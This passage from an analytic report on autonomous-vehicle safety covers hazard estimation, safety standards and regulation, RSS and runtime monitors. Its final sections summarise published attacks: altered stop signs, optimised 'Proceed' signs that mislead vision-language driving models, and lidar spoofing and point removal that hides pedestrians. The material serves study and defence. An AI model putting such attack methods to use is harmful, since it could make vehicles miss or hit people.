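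### Estimating what nobody has met yet

None of this shows how many kinds of dangerous situation the company has yet to discover. Statisticians have a partial answer, which goes back to the work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. If someone has recorded *N* events and sorted them into kinds, and *N*₁ of those kinds occurred exactly once, then

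$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 surprises, meaning events in which the vehicle's model of a person turned out to be wrong. Engineers sort them into 140 kinds, 40 of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 40/2,000, or 2%. If the fleet logs ten surprises a day, a new kind should appear about every five days.

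The reasoning is simple. Take one of the 2,000 events out of the log and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. It would have been new only if it was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 40 events. More formally, if a surprise is of kind *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, the expected share of surprises belonging to unseen kinds after *N* events is

$$\sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^N$$

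and the expected value of *N*₁/*N* is the same sum with *N* − 1 in place of *N*. For a long log the difference is negligible.

The error in this estimate could be large. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on automated discovery, gives general error bounds of the order of 1/√*N*. For *N* = 2,000 events, that is about 2 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself. The typical error may be smaller, but a company that wanted a guarantee to within a tenth of a percentage point would need about a million logged surprises. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of this quantity has a reliably small relative error for every possible distribution, so the user has to assume something about how the probabilities of rare kinds of event decrease.

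The result also depends on how finely the engineers sort events. If they merge the 40 single events into broad groups such as "unusual pedestrian", *N*₁ can fall to zero, which makes the estimated chance of something new zero too, although nothing on the road has changed. The estimate also doesn't distinguish a new kind of harmless hesitation from a new way to hit a person.

A neural network may not learn to recognise a kind of situation from a single example, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions that have fewer examples in the data than a chosen threshold. For instance, a fleet's network may fail to recognise a kneeling road worker even after the fleet has recorded three.

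Hauer and colleagues approached the problem from the other end in *Did we test all scenarios for automated and autonomous driving systems?* (2019). They treated it as a coupon-collector problem: if every packet contains one of several coupons, how many packets must someone open to get them all? Here each recorded traffic scene is a packet and each type of scenario is a coupon. With 50 equally common types, a collector needs on average

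$$50 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{50}\right) \approx 225$$

scenes. Real scenarios are far from equally common, and the rarest dominates the result. If one type makes up one scene in 10,000, a 95% chance of recording it at least once takes about 30,000 scenes.

When some types of scene are more likely than others, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes how to estimate the number of scenes needed by simulation. A computer draws scenes at random until every type has appeared, repeats this many times, and finds the number of draws that was enough in, say, 95% of the runs. The method requires a known number of types. A company can use it to estimate how much to record before the types on its list are likely to have appeared, but not to discover types missing from the list.

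Both calculations assume that the events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that the engineers notice each event and sort it correctly. Changes on the road break the assumption of an unchanging distribution. Suppose a scooter-hire scheme opens in the city on Monday. The estimate that morning is still 2%, because all 2,000 logged surprises happened before the scheme opened, even if half of the coming week's surprises involve riders doing things the fleet has never recorded. Expanding to another city has the same effect.

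The software also changes. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, discusses Waymo robotaxis that drove past school buses while children were getting on or off. He argues that if the failures were new in the autumn of 2025, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. The same objection applies to a log of surprises, since an update can remove some kinds of surprise and create others. A company can restart the count after every major change, but *N* is then small again and the estimate is weak.

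### What the newer standards require of machine learning

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 apply to any technology, while ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, specifically covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 connects to ISO 26262 because a neural network can fail through a hardware or coding fault, and to ISO 21448 because it can also fail by having learned too little.

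Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive requirements for the network from what the whole vehicle must do. They specify and check data much as they would a mechanical part. For midblock crossings, a team would list the people, clothing, light and weather that the recordings must include, look for gaps and wrong labels, and keep the test data separate from the training data. It would then analyse the remaining errors, argue that the risk is acceptable, and monitor the network in service. If the team retrains the network, it has to reconsider that argument.

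This addresses one of the weaknesses in the safety-case branch above, since a data specification could have required recordings of people pushing bicycles. But someone still has to think of a case, such as the man with the mirror, before the team can require recordings of it.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the automated driving system as a whole, from design through verification and validation. Developers therefore have to show that the complete vehicle drives safely with a given neural network, as well as that the network does well on its own test data. The specification does not set an error rate that every pedestrian detector must meet.

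End-to-end networks make the safety argument harder to write. One step in the invented branch is that the system keeps a record of a person's earlier positions. Engineers can check this in a conventional tracker, but an end-to-end network may not keep such a record. The company then has to rely more on how the vehicle behaves in tests, which makes it more important to have chosen the right tests.

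### Which laws require a safety case

All of these standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The position in November 2026 was as follows:

| Rules | Status | Do they require a safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation under the 1958 Agreement | Adopted on 24 June 2026; in force probably from January 2027 | Yes, for approval of a vehicle type |
| UN global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement | Adopted the same day; each country decides how to bring it into national law | Yes, but it does not bind manufacturers directly |
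| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; important regulations and the safety principles still to come | Not in the Act's own test; regulations could add one |
| US federal rules | No general safety standard for automated driving; several proposals | No |

The UN rules require the most of manufacturers. A manufacturer must operate an audited safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and document a safety case covering the whole driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report safety-relevant events. The vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

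The rules contain few numbers. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft. One provision states only that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Authorities can audit the company and demand further tests, so a great deal depends on their expertise.

Reports differ on when the regulation takes effect. An article published by Connected Automated Driving on 8 July expected it to take effect about a month later. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the UN working party told AFP it would be January 2027. January is more plausible for the 1958 Agreement, which gives member countries six months to object to a new regulation. Members of that agreement accept each other's approvals, but the United States, Canada and China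 belong only to the 1998 Agreement, which has no such requirement.

Britain's Act makes an "authorised self-driving entity" legally responsible for how a vehicle drives itself, and requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A Statement of Safety Principles will guide ministers when they authorise vehicles and review the fleet's performance each year. Clinch and Chamberlayne's *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* criticises the draft's ten principles for leaving out data collection, monitoring and resilience to cyberattack. A company would need data collection and monitoring to learn that an assumption had failed, although other regulations may still cover the omitted topics.

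The draft principles describe behaviour and set no numerical targets. The trade body techUK supports this approach in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Parliament still has to approve the final version, and techUK expects the consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year. In their 2022 report, which led to the Act, the Law Commissions recommended that applicants submit a safety case. The government can still require one through regulations. Britain is also a party to the 1958 Agreement.

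The United States voted for the global technical regulation, but this did not change American law. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. Part of the reason is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. A standard that sets a stopping distance fits this system much better than one that requires an official to judge an argument.

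American proposals in 2026 would mostly remove obstacles to vehicles without human drivers. In June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for these vehicles (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In October NHTSA proposed easing some lighting rules (The Legal 500, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA's plans point towards objective, repeatable tests.

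Koopman favours federal tests for high-risk situations such as school buses and pedestrian crossings, though he accepts that a road test cannot conclusively prove a vehicle safe. Such tests would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and give regulators firmer grounds for a recall, but they would cover only the situations their writers thought of. Uber's 2018 software might have passed a test with a walking dummy, provided it kept classifying the dummy as a pedestrian. A dummy pushing a bicycle might have exposed the problem, but only if the test's writers had thought to include one.

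### Can a safety case become paperwork?

The main objection to safety cases comes from the loss of a British military Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work largely as documentation. They missed a dangerous arrangement of fuel and hot-air pipes that a careful safety case should have caught. A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same assumption.

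In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, writes that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it is unsafe. The company also chooses which claims to make, pays for most of the evidence and knows far more about the software than any official who reads the safety case.

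Defenders reply that a good safety case makes it easier to prove the company wrong. It lets an outsider ask how the company found its 12,000 crossings, or how many late predictions it logged last month, rather than only whether a robotaxi is safe. UL 4600 relies on independent assessment to check the argument, and on indicators that can show a claim to be false once the vehicles are in service. These checks are a good answer to the Nimrod case, where long experience without a disaster replaced a search for hazards, but they work only if the indicators measure the right thing and someone acts on them.

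The school-bus incidents suggest how difficult that is. Waymo had set out its approach to safety cases in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023), but its vehicles kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, after what Koopman counts as two failed fixes. The reports came mainly from Austin because school buses there carry enforcement cameras, which Waymo did not control. Koopman asks whether other companies would discover such violations before the public did.

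He also asks what should make a company stop driving once it knows of a problem. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. A safety case could have set in advance how many school buses the vehicles could pass illegally before Waymo had to stop driving. Approval authorities could insist on such limits under the UN rules, but the guidance on what evidence to expect was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) described it.

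## Assuming limits on what others may do instead of predicting it

A vehicle that relies on predicting a pedestrian's path is in danger whenever the prediction is wrong, and no safety case can list every way it could be wrong. Some engineers therefore try to make safety depend less on prediction. They assume limits on how others may move, such as how hard the car in front can brake or how fast a person can walk, and require the vehicle to stay safe whatever others do within those limits.

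The system estimated a 65% chance that the woman near the crossing would walk on and a 35% chance that she would turn on to the road. A planner that assumes limits on her movement doesn't need either figure. It has to slow down if she could reach the vehicle's lane before the vehicle could stop, even if she will probably walk on. Predictions can still help the planner drive smoothly, but a wrong one should then reduce comfort, not safety.

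### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known version of this idea is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology. They point out that no vehicle can promise never to be in a collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours drive into it. RSS aims instead at a car that never causes one. It turns the legal duty of care into formulas, starting from five rules:

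1. Don't run into anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you. A green light does not entitle a car to hit one that is stuck in the junction.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. According to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety*, this takes priority over rules about lane lines and hard shoulders.

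For a car following another in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho)^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *v*ᵣ | Speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| *v*_f | Speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
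| *a*_accel | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *a*_brake | Weakest braking that the rear car will then apply | 4 m/s² |
| *a*_front | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for half a second, covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s. It then needs 32 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.06 metres, so the gap must be at least 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres. If the gap shrinks below this, the rear car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again.

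The proof only has to check the gap at the start and at the end, because once the rear car is faster, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this replaces a question about the future with a condition the car can check from present speeds and positions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the same result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

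The theorem holds only if the car has measured the gap and both speeds correctly, responds in time, and has the grip to brake at 4 m/s². It also assumes that the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than its limit. Changing that one limit changes the gap considerably:

| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Safe gap at 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
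| No limit (it may stop instantly) | 39.8 m |

Hasuo compares RSS to a contract in which each road user behaves responsibly and may assume that the others do too. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on RSS, likewise gives its formal guarantee for the case where everyone complies. The contract does not cover every crash. If the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, a car following at the required gap may have no room to stop or swerve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the following car to assume that this will not happen, because always preparing for it would require a much longer gap than is normal on a motorway. They concede that nobody may be clearly responsible for the resulting crash.

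### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, partly meets this aim. It lists common driving situations and, for each, the movements of other road users that a developer must take into account. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the working group's overview, IEEE (2022), defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

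For a pedestrian on or near a crossing, for example, including one who crosses against the signal, the developer has to assume a maximum speed, turning rate and response time. The overview gives these limits as symbols, without values. A companion document from IEEE (2024) describes how to choose the values, update them as a situation develops and check them. The working group notes on its page, IEEE's *WG*, that following this guidance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

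The pedestrian speeds that the working group collected from published research show why it is hard to choose a limit. Pedestrians at a crosswalk without signals averaged 1.5 m/s in one source. In another, people crossing illegally averaged 1.8 m/s and reached 4.6 m/s. The highest speed in the table is 12.4 m/s, roughly Usain Bolt's top speed. A limit of 12.4 m/s would be absurd in traffic, but the definition of "reasonably foreseeable" does not settle whether 2 m/s or 5 m/s is right beside a school. If a developer picks the lower limit, its vehicles can drive faster, but it has to justify the choice.

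### Reachable sets, and what they would have done in Tempe

The car-following formula works along a single lane, but people on foot can move in any direction. For them, engineers can calculate a reachable set, which contains every position that a person could occupy at a given moment without exceeding the limits. If the only limit is a top speed *w*, the set after *t* seconds is a disc around the person's present position *p*₀:

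$$R(t) = \{\,p : \lVert p - p_0 \rVert \le w\,t\,\}$$

More detailed versions also limit acceleration and turning. The planner then searches for a path that avoids each set at the moment it applies to and ends with the vehicle stopped. If the planner always has such a path in reserve, the vehicle can stop safely whatever people do within the limits.

Assuming such limits might have prevented the death in Tempe. At 2.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. If she was walking at 1.4 m/s, she was 3.5 metres to the side of the point where the SUV hit her. If the software had instead assumed only that she could move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, her reachable set after 2.5 seconds would have had a radius of 5 metres and included that point. The SUV was 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres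 to stop. The software's changing labels for her would not have mattered, as long as the limits for a vehicle, a bicycle and an "other" object all allowed that much sideways movement.

The same calculation would make ordinary driving very slow. A vehicle travelling at 12 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², takes 2.8 seconds to stop. In that time someone moving at 2 m/s can cover 5.6 metres, so the vehicle would have to slow down for almost anyone on the pavement beside its lane.

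Designers therefore make the limits depend on who has priority. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes reachable areas by Althoff and colleagues that exclude any behaviour for which the other person alone would be to blame. RSS similarly lets a vehicle assume that people will not suddenly run into its path on a road with a pavement where cars have priority. If someone has already stepped out and the vehicle can still stop, it must brake. That rule would have applied to Herzberg, who was in the road when the radar first detected her.

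On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, RSS assumes that someone standing in the road could set off in any direction. It also assumes that the person responds to danger within half a second and then stops, which is optimistic for a child chasing a ball or someone who has not noticed the car. With acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the person moves 50 centimetres, so the vehicle has to stay at least that far away. For a person running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same values and give a distance of roughly 15 metres, but their formula yields only about 5 metres.

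### People hidden from view

The vehicle has no position from which to calculate a reachable set for people its sensors cannot see. If it assumed that every blind spot hid something moving arbitrarily fast, it could never pull out past the corner of a building. RSS therefore limits the speed that a vehicle has to expect of hidden road users. The 2017 paper allows the vehicle to assume that a child behind a parked car will not run out. It therefore does not account for the kind of event in which a robotaxi struck a child in Santa Monica in 2026.

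A stricter rule is to drive slowly enough to stop before the edge of the hidden area. If the edge is *d* metres ahead, the stopping distance must not exceed *d*. At the highest permitted speed the two are equal:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v^2 + 2at\,v - 2ad = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

With the edge 5 metres ahead, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s²,

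$$v = -2.1 + \sqrt{4.41 + 70} \approx 6.5 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 14.6 mph. This guarantee depends on a dry road and on the system detecting the person as soon as they come into view.

The permitted speed also falls as the vehicle gets closer. It is 8 mph at 2 metres from the edge and zero at the edge itself, so a vehicle that always obeyed the rule could never drive past a parked van. To get past, it needs an assumption about how fast someone might emerge. Suppose there are *s* metres between the van and the vehicle's path, and a hidden person can move at up to *w* metres per second. The vehicle will have stopped before the person reaches its path if

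$$t + \frac{v}{a} \le \frac{s}{w}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le a\left(\frac{s}{w} - t\right)$$

With a gap of 2 metres and the same reaction time and braking, the vehicle may drive at up to 12.7 mph if it assumes people emerge at no more than 1.8 m/s, the average for illegal crossings in the IEEE table. If it allows for the maximum of 4.6 m/s, the limit falls to 2.1 mph. Few passengers would accept such a low speed on a street lined with parked cars. A company whose vehicles drive faster than this is accepting some risk to a running child, and it should state how much in its safety case.

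### Programs that can overrule the planner

Limits protect people only if the vehicle obeys them. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks each path from the planner while the vehicle is driving. It passes safe paths to the steering and brakes, and replaces unsafe ones with a fallback, such as braking to a stop. Its main attraction is that engineers may be able to verify a simple monitor even when the planner is a neural network they cannot fully analyse.

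The proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* also applies to code generated from the formal model. Monitors derived from that model compare it with the behaviour of simulated cars and report any mismatch. This matters because even a correct proof does not ensure safety if its physical model is wrong.

A monitor also depends on its information about the road. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor in a roadside computer that receives planned paths from several automated vehicles. The computer predicts how other road users will move over the next three seconds, draws an enlarged box around each road user and checks whether any boxes overlap. If a vehicle's plan is unsafe, the computer sends it another path, with braking always available as a last resort. In simulations with seven driving systems, the monitor reduced safety violations by 87.8% on average. But the design assumes accurate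 perception and motion prediction, so it reintroduces the dependence on forecasts that RSS tries to reduce.

Wang and colleagues chose a roadside computer because separate monitors can interfere with each other. For example, at a junction without signals, two vehicles may each stop to avoid the other and then wait indefinitely.

A monitor that uses the planner's list of objects cannot detect a pedestrian missing from that list, but one with its own sensors is more likely to. The Volvo emergency braking that Uber switched off in Tempe could have acted as a crude monitor of this second kind.

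### Putting a margin around a forecast

Conformal prediction keeps the forecast but measures how far wrong it tends to be. Suppose a company has 999 recorded crossings that it did not use to train its prediction network. For each one, it measures the distance between the person's actual position after two seconds and the predicted one. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the 950th, which is, say, 0.9 metres. A circle of that radius around the next prediction will contain the person with a probability of at least 95%, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. In general, with *n* recorded cases and an accepted failure rate *α*, the radius is the error at position

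$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method works with any predictor, however bad, since larger errors simply produce a larger circle. The planner can then avoid the circle instead of everywhere the person could physically go, which usually leaves it more room.

The guarantee assumes that the new crossing comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. As with the log of surprises, a change on the road or in the software can break this assumption. The 95% is also an average over all crossings, so the circle could miss everyone in a group that makes up 2% of crossings and still reach 95% overall by containing 97% of everyone else. 95% is far too low for a collision guarantee on its own. To promise no more than one miss in a million, the company would need at least 999,999 recorded crossings.

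Another line of work includes the errors of perception in the design of the vehicle's controller. For a car following another, Yan and colleagues use their model of missed detections and measurement noise to calculate control settings that keep the expected squared deviation from the desired state below a bound *M*. A standard inequality turns this into a probability:

$$P(\text{deviation} \ge g) \le \frac{M}{g^2}$$

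If *M* were 1 square metre, the chance of the following gap being wrong by 5 metres or more at a given moment would be at most 4%. The actual chance may be much lower, but the bound alone does not rule out a collision. The result also requires engineers to know in advance how often detections fail and how long the failures last. They can measure this for cars ahead on a motorway, but not for a kind of pedestrian the system has never recognised.

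### What remains outside the limits

All these methods apply a limit or margin to a detected object, except when they assume that someone may be hidden in a blind spot. If perception misses a person in plain view, the system can't compute a following distance or reachable set for her, and the monitor has no object to check.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. They want dangerous sensing mistakes to occur less than once in a billion hours of driving, and propose three independent subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake (missing a danger or reporting a false one) with probability *p* per hour, the chance that the combined system makes either mistake is at most

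$$6\,c\,p^2$$

Here *c* is how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance. With *p* = 10⁻⁵ and *c* = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. But if 1% of one subsystem's failures coincide with a failure of another, *c* is 1,000 and the bound is 600 times the target.

The paper argues that failures will rarely coincide because sensors fail differently. In bad weather, for example, a camera may miss an object while lidar reports one that does not exist. This is plausible for weather, but less so for an unusual-looking person if the subsystems learned from similar recordings. The voting rule also has a drawback, because the vehicle carries on if one subsystem detects a danger and the other two miss it.

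Limits that are too wide can instead leave a vehicle with no route that counts as safe. If two people stand on opposite kerbs 6 metres apart and the limit is 2 m/s, their reachable sets meet in the middle of the road after 1.5 seconds, and from then on no path between them is clear. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the "freezing robot" problem in 2010. In a dense enough crowd, a robot that plans this way stops because every route forward counts as unsafe, although a person would get through. They argued that better predictions of each individual would not solve the problem, because people get through crowds by making room for one another. They proposed modelling how the robot and the people around it adjust to each other, which makes the robot depend on a prediction of cooperation.

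Priority rules let a vehicle keep moving without predicting what others will do, but only by assuming that they will give way. A vehicle that assumes less may stop in a lane of moving traffic, where another driver can run into it. People who learn that it always yields can also take advantage of it.

Narrow limits keep traffic flowing, but people may then act in ways the designers did not allow for. If the designers assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, the vehicle is as unprepared for someone running at 4 m/s as Uber's software was for a midblock pedestrian. But because the developer has written the assumption down as a number, its vehicles can record each time someone exceeds it. A safety case could use that count as an indicator and require lower speeds on streets where it rises.

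## When people deceive or take advantage of the model

In the failures described so far, the vehicle's model of other road users was wrong by accident. People can also cause problems deliberately. Some deceive the model, for example by altering a stop sign so that the software reads it as a speed limit sign. Others take advantage of the vehicle's caution while its model remains accurate, as when a pedestrian steps into the road because he knows that a robotaxi will detect him and stop. Better perception makes the software harder to deceive, but it also makes it safer for pedestrians to step out in front of the vehicle.

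### Altered signs

A neural network can misclassify an input that differs only slightly from one it classifies correctly. Researchers call the input an adversarial example when someone designed the change to cause the error. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. Their network gave the wrong answer they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. In one example, the network read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

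The team had built the networks itself, and they classified images already cropped to the sign, whereas a vehicle first has to find the sign in a street scene. No vehicle acted on their classifications. The experiment showed that such errors persist across changes of distance and angle, but it could not show what a car on sale would do.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that aim to hide a sign from the software and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling US brands. They drove each car at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a car park. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same model, succeeded every time. The overall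 success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks on networks the attacker had not studied.

Three of the four models also remembered signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they still had it on record a minute later and dropped it only when the car had passed the spot. This makes hiding a sign much harder and inventing one much easier. Suppose a car has ten chances to register a sign, and an attack works on each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

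$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = p^{10}, \qquad P(\text{false sign registers}) = 1-(1-p)^{10}$$

With *p* = 0.5, the attacker hides a real sign about once in a thousand attempts but almost always succeeds in planting a false one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason the attacks failed, but their stop-sign results do not fit that explanation well. The only model without the memory resisted every attack, while the model that failed had it. Differences in how the manufacturers trained their networks may matter more. The tests also covered only driver assistance at walking pace in bright sunshine, so they provide little evidence about how a robotaxi would perform at night.

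### Systems that read text in the scene

People can also deceive vision-language models with written words, because these models read the text in a scene. If a person holds up a sign with the word "Proceed", the model may treat it as an instruction, whereas a human driver knows that the sign has no authority over the car.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on DriveLM, a research system that drives by answering questions about the scene. When people were crossing the street, DriveLM stopped correctly despite a sign that read "Proceed", but it drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. Signs the team had optimised worked in up to 81.8% of cases in simulation, and in at least 87% in the best results on a small robotic vehicle.

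Ignoring all text to avoid being deceived would also be dangerous. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two examples from edited photographs of real streets. In one, a vision-language model mistook an advertisement for a direction and planned a right turn. In the other, it was told to drive forward and did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. Adding a program that judged whether each text was relevant corrected the second error and stopped the vehicle. These are individual cases and don't give a success rate. They show that a system has to work out who put up a text and with what authority, just as it has to tell a police officer from another pedestrian.

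Neither study tested a commercial robotaxi. In Waymo's design, a misleading sign would have to get past the sensor-fusion network and the path-checking layer as well as the vision-language model.

### False and missing objects in lidar

An attacker can add false points to a lidar's data by shining well-timed laser pulses at the sensor. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to create a false obstacle about five metres in front of a vehicle running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Adding points in the shape of a wall failed because the detection network did not detect them as an obstacle. When the team chose the points using full knowledge of the network, about 75% of attempts succeeded. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving vehicle brake suddenly and kept another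 waiting at a junction.

Hiding a real person from a self-driving car is more dangerous than making it detect one who isn't there. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) made a lidar and its software discard genuine reflections from obstacles. With the target car moving at 5 km/h, they removed 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of attempts. They also removed pedestrians from the lidar data outdoors. Adding a camera did not fully protect against the attack, which cut detection rates by between 43% and 76% in three systems that combine camera and lidar. The attack also caused a car to hit a pedestrian at a crossing, but this was in a simulator under ideal conditions for the attacker.

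Two existing defences failed against this attack. The team proposed two others. One looks for the false "shadow" that the missing points leave. It caught 91.2% of attacks but raised false alarms in 17.5% of normal cases, far too many for a vehicle that brakes at each alarm. The other caught all the attacks in the team's data and raised false alarms in 0.02% of normal cases, but an attacker who knows about it may be able to adapt.

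Both results are from older equipment. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) confirms that the 75% figure applies to Apollo 2.5, the current version in 2019. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, mainly to avoid interference from other lidars. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes this as an effective defence against added points. These features protect less well against removal, where the attacker only has to drown out the real return. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier tests in which none of them was enough to prevent missed pedestrians. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) reports that adapted attacks still work against lidars with timing patterns, and proposes a sensor that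 changes its pulses unpredictably with every shot. The 2019 success rate is therefore a poor guide to current lidars, but removal attacks remain a threat.

Distance and speed also used to make laser attacks on lidar harder. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that an attacker outside the vehicle must aim precisely and keep the laser on the sensor, which is hard when the target is moving. It examines malware hidden inside the lidar as a way round this. But *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks a moving vehicle, built to test attacks at high speed and long range. It also reports a removal attack on a vehicle running Autoware and travelling at 5 km/h on a closed private road at night.

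An attacker may be able to deceive a lidar with mirrors instead of a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested mirrors on the road, but only at low speed, in dry weather and with one family of lidars. ISO 21448 includes a similar hypothetical example, in which a man carries a mirror across the road.

### One object that hides from two sensors

Engineers often respond to such results by pointing out that a vehicle has several kinds of sensor, a defence that depends on at least one of them remaining accurate. A sticker changes what a camera records but hardly affects lidar, and a laser aimed at the lidar need not affect the camera.

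Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged that assumption with objects whose shape alone kept both sensors from detecting them, such as a traffic cone that looked slightly worn. On recorded street scenes, the detection software in Apollo and Autoware missed the objects more than 90% of the time. A lidar on a real vehicle missed a printed version in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up both sensors missed it at 85 to 90% of positions. In a simulator, a vehicle running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none.

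The team knew the software in detail, although objects made for one system also deceived another about 75% of the time. The tests left out radar, which might have detected the objects. Even so, the result undermines any calculation that treats sensor failures as independent. Mobileye's voting scheme had a bound of 6*cp*² on the combined failure rate, where *p* is each subsystem's probability of failure per hour and *c* is the factor for shared failures. If the same object always defeats two subsystems, the extra sensor adds no protection, *c* rises to 1/*p*, and the bound becomes 6*p*. At *p* = 10⁻⁵, that is 100,000 times higher than the bound for independent failures.

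### Driving in a way that misleads prediction

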